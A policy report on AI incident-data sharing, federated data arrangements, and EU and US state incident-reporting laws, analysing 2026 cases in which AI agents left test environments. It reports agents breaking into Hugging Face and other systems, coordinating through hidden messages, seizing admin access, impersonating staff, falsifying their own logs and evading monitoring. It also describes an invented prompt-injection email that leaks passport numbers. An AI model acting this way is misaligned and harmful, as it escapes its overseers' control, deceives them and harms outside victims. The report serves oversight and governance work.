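# Sharing AI incident and evaluation data: what stops it, and what federated arrangements can change

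## What is to be shared, with whom, and what stands in the way

AI incident data describe what went wrong when AI systems were in use, and evaluation data are the results of tests run beforehand to find problems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of these records. Regulators need them to see which risks are real, and other developers need them because a trick that breaks one model's safeguards may well break another's.

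Aviation solved a version of this problem with industry-wide reporting schemes, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, holds up as a model. According to the proposal, each AI developer keeps detailed logs of its own failures but sees nobody else's. Public collections cover incidents from many developers, but in less detail. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from the public, and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, both rely on news articles. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that neither collection holds the logs and system details that would explain a failure, so a reader can learn that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but seldom why.

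### Incidents, near misses and evaluation data

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. Evaluation data means the test questions, model outputs, scores, and notes on method from a safety test.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Published definitions differ on whether near misses count. Suppose an agent (an AI system that acts on its own, for example by running code or sending email) tries to delete a company's customer records, and a permission check stops it. Wei and Heim would count that as an incident, because their definition includes events that could have caused harm. The AI Incident Database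 probably would too, since McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, give the database's definition as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".

The OECD would classify the same event as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reserves "incident" for events that actually cause injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, violate rights, or damage property, communities or the environment. Statutes set their own thresholds. Anyone who adds up counts from two sources is therefore likely to be combining different kinds of event.

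### Two invented records

A travel company uses an AI agent to manage its bookings mailbox. A stranger sends an email with instructions hidden in the text (a prompt injection), and the agent follows them and sends passport numbers to an outside address. The company's record of the incident might look like the following invented example.

| Field | Invented entry | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Agent emailed 212 customers' passport numbers to an unknown address | Yes. It admits a harm that customers can sue over |
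| Dates | Happened 3 March, noticed 9 March | Somewhat. Six days looks like poor monitoring |
| Model and version | Supplier's model, version of 20 February | Hardly, though it names the supplier |
| Tools | Mailbox, booking database, outgoing email | Hardly. Public manuals cover much of it |
| Triggering email | Full text with the hidden instructions | Yes. It is a recipe until others have fixed the same weakness |
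| Activity log | Every input and output of the session, with times | Yes. Customers' personal data runs all through it |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model produced while working out its next step | Yes. More personal data, and rivals could study it |
| Instructions and code | The company's standing prompt and the filters around the model | Yes. A trade secret, and a map for the next attacker |
| Cause | An update on 28 February switched off the filter for outside email | Yes. The most useful line for other companies, and for the customers' lawyers |

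Dates, version and tools are easy to share but do little to explain an incident. Explaining it requires the log, the trace and the cause. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had failed to recognise the command hidden in the email or had recognised it and complied anyway, and the two failures may well need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report include redacted logs, the exact version and a description of the tools, while the developer keeps the complete logs and provides them to investigators on request.

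The OECD has tried to settle which fields everyone should fill in when reporting an AI incident. Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, kept 29 and made seven of them mandatory. They add that policymakers may want further guidelines for obtaining causes and mitigations, which are the difficult fields, from actors with privileged access.

For the evaluation record, imagine that an outside institute tests whether an unreleased model could help a beginner with dangerous laboratory work.

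| Field | Invented entry | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 300 questions about handling a virus, written by specialists | Yes. Some are hazardous in themselves, and if a developer trained on them the score would measure memory |
| Model under test | Unreleased version with its safeguards off | Yes. It gives away product plans, and a thief could misuse it |
| Set-up | Ten attempts per question, web search allowed | Hardly, and without it nobody can compare scores |
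| Model outputs | 3,000 answers | Yes. The correct ones are instructions |
| Score | 61 per cent, against 48 for specialists | Somewhat. Bad publicity, and a signal to rivals |
| Notes on method | 14 faulty questions dropped; some outputs mentioned being in a test | Somewhat. Embarrassing, but a reader needs them to judge the score |

The institute does not want the developer to see its questions, and the developer does not want the institute to hold its model. Some of the material is also unsafe to publish, whoever owns it. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes plans to circulate certain safety resources privately because they carry information hazards, meaning that the knowledge itself could help somebody do harm.

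### Who receives the data, and for what

Not every receiver needs every field. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written partly at Google DeepMind, proposed an early way to divide the information among receivers. Governments would get everything, including details of training methods and computing hardware. Other developers and independent experts would get the material on risks, harms and safeguards, including safety evaluation results, but not the details of how to build the model. A developer would receive information only if it also contributed, to prevent free-riding.

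Kolt and colleagues concede that the split is not entirely clean, because a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safety measure and part of what makes the model good. They also say that a public body receiving the data should be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it, and do so impartially, and they expect governments to need significant time and talent to build these abilities.

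The purpose of a transfer matters as much as the receiver. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments, aimed at collective learning. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it generally flows one way. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it in real time. The travel company is responding when it cuts its agent off from the mailbox, reporting when it notifies a data protection authority, and sharing information if it sends the malicious email to other companies that run agents.

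Near misses belong mostly with sharing, on the Frontier Model Forum's view, because a broad duty to report them would bury the serious cases and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, companies on which such a duty would fall, so they have an interest in a narrow one. (The Frontier Model Forum itself, according to its slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST in May 2026, takes no part in mandatory reporting.)

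The mechanism behind the argument is still plausible. A company that must formally report whatever it tells its peers will tell them less. Wei and Heim, who don't have the same stake in the outcome, reach a related conclusion from reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries. They find that systems for learning and systems for holding companies to account tend to need opposite designs, and that few systems manage both. An agency that collects voluntary reports and also issues fines will probably receive few reports.

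### Four kinds of barrier

Administrative barriers are procedural obstacles, such as having no obvious addressee, an unclear threshold for reporting, duplicate forms or too few staff. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models repeatedly asked the team where to send it. Often it had to go to several places, each with a different form. Longer forms were not necessarily more useful. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location, but of these, most forms had a dedicated field only for the model's name.

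A commercial barrier exists when sharing data would help a firm's rivals or hurt its reputation. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model plausibly has the same flaw. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats worries about privacy and reputation as an engineering problem that can be solved by removing names and pooling the data. That seems insufficient for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them, and Kolt and colleagues note that readers can sometimes identify a developer from the evaluations it ran.

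Legal barriers come from liability, competition law, privacy, contracts and secrecy rules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists antitrust, liability and contracts among the problems still to solve. Liability is a barrier because one side in a lawsuit can compel the other to produce internal documents, a process called discovery, and a frank account of what went wrong can then become evidence for the plaintiff. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this makes the companies best able to understand AI failures the most reluctant to document them. Many instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident". McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and draws on eight years of running it, but he gives no count of companies.

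A barrier is technical when the data was never recorded, cannot be compared with other records, or would be unsafe to copy. Ezell and colleagues cite retention periods in 2025 as an example. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers terms under which they normally stored nothing. An investigator who arrives in the second month after an incident may therefore find no logs. The four kinds of barrier overlap here, since a company may delete its logs to save storage costs or to protect its users' privacy.

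### Four arrangements under one name

One family of proposals tries to get round these barriers by leaving the data where it is. The usual word is "federated", and it is a poor guide. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, use it for a central standard whose minimum requirements many bodies then adapt. McGregor uses it for an ecosystem of organisations that each collect incidents and share them. Engineers usually mean that the computation goes to the data. At least four different things travel under "federated" or "local":

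1. Separate databases with a common format, where each organisation keeps its own collection but fills in the same fields. National regulators would have this if they all adopted the OECD's 29 criteria.
2. A query that travels to the records, where every holder runs the same question on its own files and returns only the answer. A regulator might ask six developers how often their agents emailed personal data to strangers last quarter, and get back six numbers.
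3. A model that travels to the test data, where the holder of the data runs the model on site and returns only the scores. A hospital could try out a diagnostic model on its own patients' scans this way.
4. A model and test data that meet inside sealed hardware, in a part of a processor (a secure enclave) whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The institute's virus questions and the developer's unreleased model could meet there, and only the score would come out.

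A common format does not hide the records by itself, since anyone who can open the database can read them. McGregor reports that the federated ecosystem he hoped for has not materialised. Sending a query or a model to the data, or processing the data in a sealed hardware enclave, requires less trust because outsiders learn a computed result and the owner never hands over the data in readable form. These methods differ in whom they protect. Sending a model to a hospital protects the scans but gives the hospital the model, whereas an enclave is supposed to protect both.

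Leaving data with its owner might remove some of the reasons for withholding it. A rival cannot study a reasoning trace that it never receives. But a court can still order a company to produce a log that it never shared, and no query will find a log that the company deleted after 30 days. The question for each real arrangement is therefore which of the four barriers disappear when the data stays with its owner.

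## How news of the 2026 AI agent incidents reached those affected

In 2026, AI agents from several companies left their test environments and acted on outsiders' computer systems. The news came out in pieces over weeks or months, often from somebody other than the developer. The dates show where warnings are delayed even before anyone argues about which records to share.

The detection delay runs from an incident until the developer notices it, and the notification delay runs from then until the developer tells the people affected. A rule that requires a report within a set number of days of discovery can shorten only the notification delay.

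### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's August technical report describes the sequence of events from OpenAI's side.

OpenAI had several chances to step in before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to an internal software service that agents had taken over with administrator rights. Staff took the service offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet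 know how important the agents' messages to each other were. Axios counted these among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement. The public first heard of it on 16 July, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the agents used.

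The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a new alert set off an internal investigation at OpenAI, and on 20 July its staff contacted Hugging Face about some Hugging Face credentials they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that this reply led OpenAI to realise the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

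For at least four days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about the same incident. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. A few matching credentials, an account name and the name of an OpenAI server were enough to link the two sets of records, which is far less information than either company's logs contained.

Hugging Face also had trouble reading its own half of the record. It first sent the log to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

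### The dates side by side

OpenAI's dates for the Hugging Face incident are first-hand. Most of the other dates in the table are second-hand and less precise. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, covers the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal and a case involving Google's Gemini. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) covers two episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October. The dates of Anthropic's July review come from Onyx Digital, a personal blog. The dates of another Anthropic case come from ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an Israeli news article that cites Reuters.

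SiliconANGLE reported on DSeWiki, a German-language wiki where OpenAI's agents left each other messages. The dates of the wiki activity come from a timeline in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which the research group Transluce published.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Affected party or government learned | Public learned | Account |
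|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July, link made 20 July | Hugging Face noticed by 16 July and told law enforcement; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal | Unclear | A month before it told the government | Australian government, by email from OpenAI | By 23 September | Fischer and Presta |
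| OpenAI's agents use DSeWiki | 24 May–22 June | Unclear; staff visited the site afterwards | A moderator found the messages in June | By 23 September, from outside researchers | SiliconANGLE; Cable and colleagues |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Test runs before 24 July | 24 July | From 27 July, from Anthropic | 30 July, from Anthropic | Onyx Digital |
| An early Claude version breaks into outside systems | January | August | Unclear | September, from Anthropic | ynet |
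| Anthropic's model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October, from Anthropic | Hoefer |
| Anthropic's model files 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | Unclear | US government, from Anthropic | October, from Anthropic | Hoefer |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked Google | Fischer and Presta |

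Public incident collections are a poor substitute for such a table. The AI Incident Database dates one of Anthropic's breaches 30 July, which is when Anthropic published, not when the model acted. Its entry for an October incident at the research organisation Epoch AI uses the date the activity began. Because these dates mark different events, delays calculated from them would be meaningless.

### Nobody had noticed

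Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before Anthropic detected the incidents. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic found out in late September, and the police heard about it perhaps two weeks later. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. A stricter reporting deadline would have removed only the part of the delay after Anthropic found out.

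The January case is worse because Anthropic discovered it seven months later and, according to ynet, an earlier company review had missed it. Such reviews are hard because the events are rare. By Onyx Digital's count, Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. In the first section's terms this is a technical barrier, but it differs from deleted logs because the records existed and nobody had read them.

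Victims may not notice an incident, so they can't always be the ones to raise the alarm. Hugging Face did, but it has a security team and AI-assisted monitoring. ComplexDiscovery reports that neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had detected the activity. A scheme that relies on affected parties to report incidents would have missed both cases.

People with no part in the incidents detected some of them. Cable and colleagues searched the public records of urlquery, a web security service that agents had been using to reach other sites. They found three attempted hacks of public data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, and signs of agent activity from at least 6 March. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added failed attempts against a US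 Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. They found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and confirmed some activity by OpenAI's agents there too, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Outsiders of this kind can establish that something happened and when, but struggle to show whose agents did it. Cable and colleagues tie only part of the urlquery activity to agents that earlier reports had attributed to OpenAI. The developer could determine from its own logs whether its agents were responsible.

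### Waiting for the inquiry, and finding an address

The Medicare delay has a different cause. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach because it wanted to finish its internal investigation first. It has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, Fischer and Presta report. The owner of a breached system may have passwords to change and logs of its own to save, so waiting to tell it makes much less sense than waiting to tell the public. Waiting makes some sense before a public announcement because early accounts of a breach are often wrong.

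In the Hugging Face case, the same company, OpenAI, told the victim on the day it made the connection. It probably helped that OpenAI needed Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. In the Australian case, the first contact would have been only an admission.

When OpenAI did write to the Australian government, it used a general public inbox. Either it had no better address or it didn't look for one. If it had none, a named office to receive such messages would easily fix that. Private victims are harder to reach, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the last of the three organisations affected in its case when it disclosed the matter publicly.

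The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, could reach those affected more easily when agents misbehaved in one of its own evaluations in late July. The agents had used GitHub, a software platform, and platforms can usually contact their users when a tester cannot. AISI's monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, staff stopped the evaluations within an hour, and AISI published a report on 4 August, according to Onyx Digital. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub and worked with it to notify the individual users the model had interacted with.

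None of this explains Google's silence about Gemini very well. Google waited nearly two months and then confirmed the three hacks only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. That looks more like a commercial barrier than an administrative one, although the tests took place at an outside lab, and Google and the lab may each have left the announcement to the other. (Whether any of these events met a legal threshold for reporting is a separate question, and for most of them a doubtful one.)

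### Developer and contractor

Developers often hire other companies to run their tests, which splits the record between two organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each said that some of their models had reached the public internet during tests run by one contractor, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers had invented a name for a fictional target and that the name turned out to belong to a real domain. People who believe a target is fictional have no reason to look for a victim. According to Onyx Digital's chronology, Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, the same day it began notifying the breached organisations, so the contractor was hearing about the breaches from its client.

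The two sides also describe the events differently. An Irregular spokesperson told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that there had been no sandbox escape and no "sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic had written that its agent went to "extensive lengths" in one attack. OpenAI attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

No developer can count the incidents at Irregular, because each sees only its own runs. Irregular could, but The Record found that the contractor gave no total and referred to "several" cases and "a handful". Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those its three clients had announced, saying that its investigation was still going on. Client confidentiality may also be a reason. It is hard to say how many days of delay the split between developer and contractor caused in any one case, but it means that a regulator who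 asked only the developers could miss incidents that a fourth client had kept quiet.

### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

The incident at Epoch AI in October went better, mainly because the tester and the affected party soon began talking. Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing company, wanted to see what agents would do with an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers, which did not exist, to ten problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The agents had permission to look on Epoch AI's website, but they also probed it for administrator passwords and posed as Epoch AI staff.

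Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news article, reports that the first event took place on 20 October and involved about 40 agents. Epoch AI's staff spotted the traffic and set up a "hotline" for the agents to write to a human. Within three hours, the agents had sent 487 messages through it and 36,411 requests to a decoy that posed as part of Epoch AI's site. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, Trajectory Labs also informed Epoch AI, which agreed that the test could continue with a local copy of its site. Some agents managed to return to the real site. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

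Both organisations then published their accounts. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events in October and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI could confirm what happened on its own servers but not which model the agents ran on, and the identification as Google's Gemini 4 Argon rests on Trajectory Labs alone. Trajectory Labs could also see that the agents were swapping techniques on a message board of their own. As with Hugging Face, each side had information that the other lacked, but Epoch AI did not have to spend days wondering who was attacking it.

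Google was a third party to this incident, and Trajectory Labs' test involved its model. Google learned of the result, but Punto Informatico could not say whether the company had improved the model's protections.

### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

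They received about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's full actions and reasoning, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for each other. They used these to work out that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main goal seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

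OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which was seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem. It also excluded the week in which OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their job did not include confirming its claims. The investigation therefore does not help establish the notification delay, and the dates rest on OpenAI's own account and what Hugging Face published.

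OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the visit. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of them to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

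Other limits came from the evidence. The datasets lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of their own record. Wijk and colleagues could not explain why so many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July. They also could not put new questions to the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down on 25 July, four days before they arrived.

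They also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and the redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. The worry is reasonable, since, as Platformer points out, OpenAI was not required to make this level of detail public.

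## Reporting required by law in the European Union and three US states

OpenAI chose to publish its account of the Hugging Face breach. Four laws require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Only the European and Californian laws applied when the agents broke in.

The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. According to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026, a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public unless the event also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers an industry-specific rule.

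### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The AI Act's duty falls on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. Article 55 requires them to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The Act sets no number of days. The numbers are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign to show how they comply. Its deadlines run from the moment a signatory learns of its model's involvement: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually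 Have?*

The duty has existed since August 2025, but the AI Office could only deal with companies informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also file reports, but the Office only has to review those from developers.

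New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York's reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that the incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That may well be earlier than in California, where the period starts on "discovering" the incident, since a company can have good grounds for suspicion days before it is sure.

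| Law | Reporting duty applies from | Report goes to | Normal deadline | Urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | AI Office | 5 to 15 days | 2 days (critical infrastructure) |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours (danger to life) |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours (danger to life) |
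| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | 24 hours (danger to life) |

Sources disagree on when incident reporting begins in Illinois, but 1 January 2027 is more likely than 1 January 2028. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments, gives the 2027 date, and Fischer and Presta also say the Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes incident reporting in a list of duties that begin on 1 January 2028. However, that list starts with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* attaches the 2028 date to those frameworks.

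### The Hugging Face breach, clause by clause

California defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. New York's final text, which IRMI reproduces, closely follows that wording, and Greenberg Traurig lists the same four kinds of event for Illinois. One clause depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which in California means a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

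The EU's "serious incident" has its own list. The table applies both lists to what OpenAI's agents did in July.

| Clause | The Hugging Face breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States: access to or theft of a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), causing death or injury | No death or injury | Fails |
| States: harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but far below 50 casualties or a billion dollars | Fails on scale |
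| States: loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no death or injury | Fails |
| States: deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some evidence of deception; the risk is a matter of judgement | Arguable |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | None | Fails |
| EU: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A break-in at a company that hosts AI models | Probably fails |
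| EU: breach of fundamental-rights law | No clear case | Probably fails |
| EU: serious harm to property or the environment | Stolen credentials and clean-up costs | Probably fails |
| EU guidance and Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Agents entered production systems | Qualifies, but neither text is binding law |

The deception clause is the only one in the state laws that requires no harm, and so the only one under which OpenAI might have owed California a report. It excludes deception in tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Some agents falsified parts of their own record, which is some evidence of deception, but it is less clear that they did this to get around OpenAI's monitoring. They had also taken over an internal service with administrator rights, but an agent can defeat a control without deceiving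 anyone. The statute also includes no measure of "materially increased" risk.

California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that threshold in any of the three states.

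New York nearly had a much wider reporting rule. An earlier version of the RAISE Act defined incidents to include a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", the National Law Review reported. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the definition also included a model acting without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. Agents that leave a test environment and attack a company fit both descriptions fairly well, though OpenAI could still have argued about how much harm they might have gone on to do. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this definition with one close to California's.

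In the EU, whether the breach had to be reported depends on how much weight the Commission's guidelines carry. Fischer and Presta explain that the Act's own list arguably leaves out the breach. The guidelines add cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they are not binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway, since it had signed the Code and not reporting would have been awkward.

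Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, even with a definition that covered it. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told the public the next day. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July, the Code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had known of the breach for a month before it told the Australian government, so any of these deadlines would have mattered if one of the laws had clearly covered the event.

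### Does the AI Act reach a model under test?

OpenAI's second possible defence in Europe is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. An internal OpenAI model still under test did most of the hacking. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* both report that lawyers doubt the Act applies for this reason.

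A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they start to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gives Hugging Face as an example. This reading fits the exemption's purpose, since testing in a closed environment endangers nobody outside it, though it oddly means that an accident can trigger a company's legal duties.

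The lawyers' reading seems closer to the text of the Act than the Commission's. Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which modestly supports the Commission. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned no such trial. If the lawyers' reading prevails, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house for months without having to report to the AI Office what the model does in that time. Nobody has yet asked a court to decide the question.

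### The AI Office's questions

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express. On 2 August the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which it used that month to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while another article on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

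The requests about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies, and those about safety went to providers of the most advanced models. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the safety requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), testing by outside experts, and the monitoring of models in use.

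On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by their agents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave the fullest public explanation for that judgement in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told Portuguese journalists the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Her complaint is understandable, because voluntary reports cover only the incidents that a company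 has found and decided to write up, so they can't establish how many incidents have occurred.

The AI Office therefore sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there were, which of them occurred in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. By then it had received all the companies' replies to the August requests and was still analysing them.

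Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said investigations could follow. The press has often overstated how far the process has got by calling it an investigation. In October Hardwareluxx noted that the Commission had neither found a breach of the Act nor imposed a penalty, and Virkkunen mentioned neither in her November remarks.

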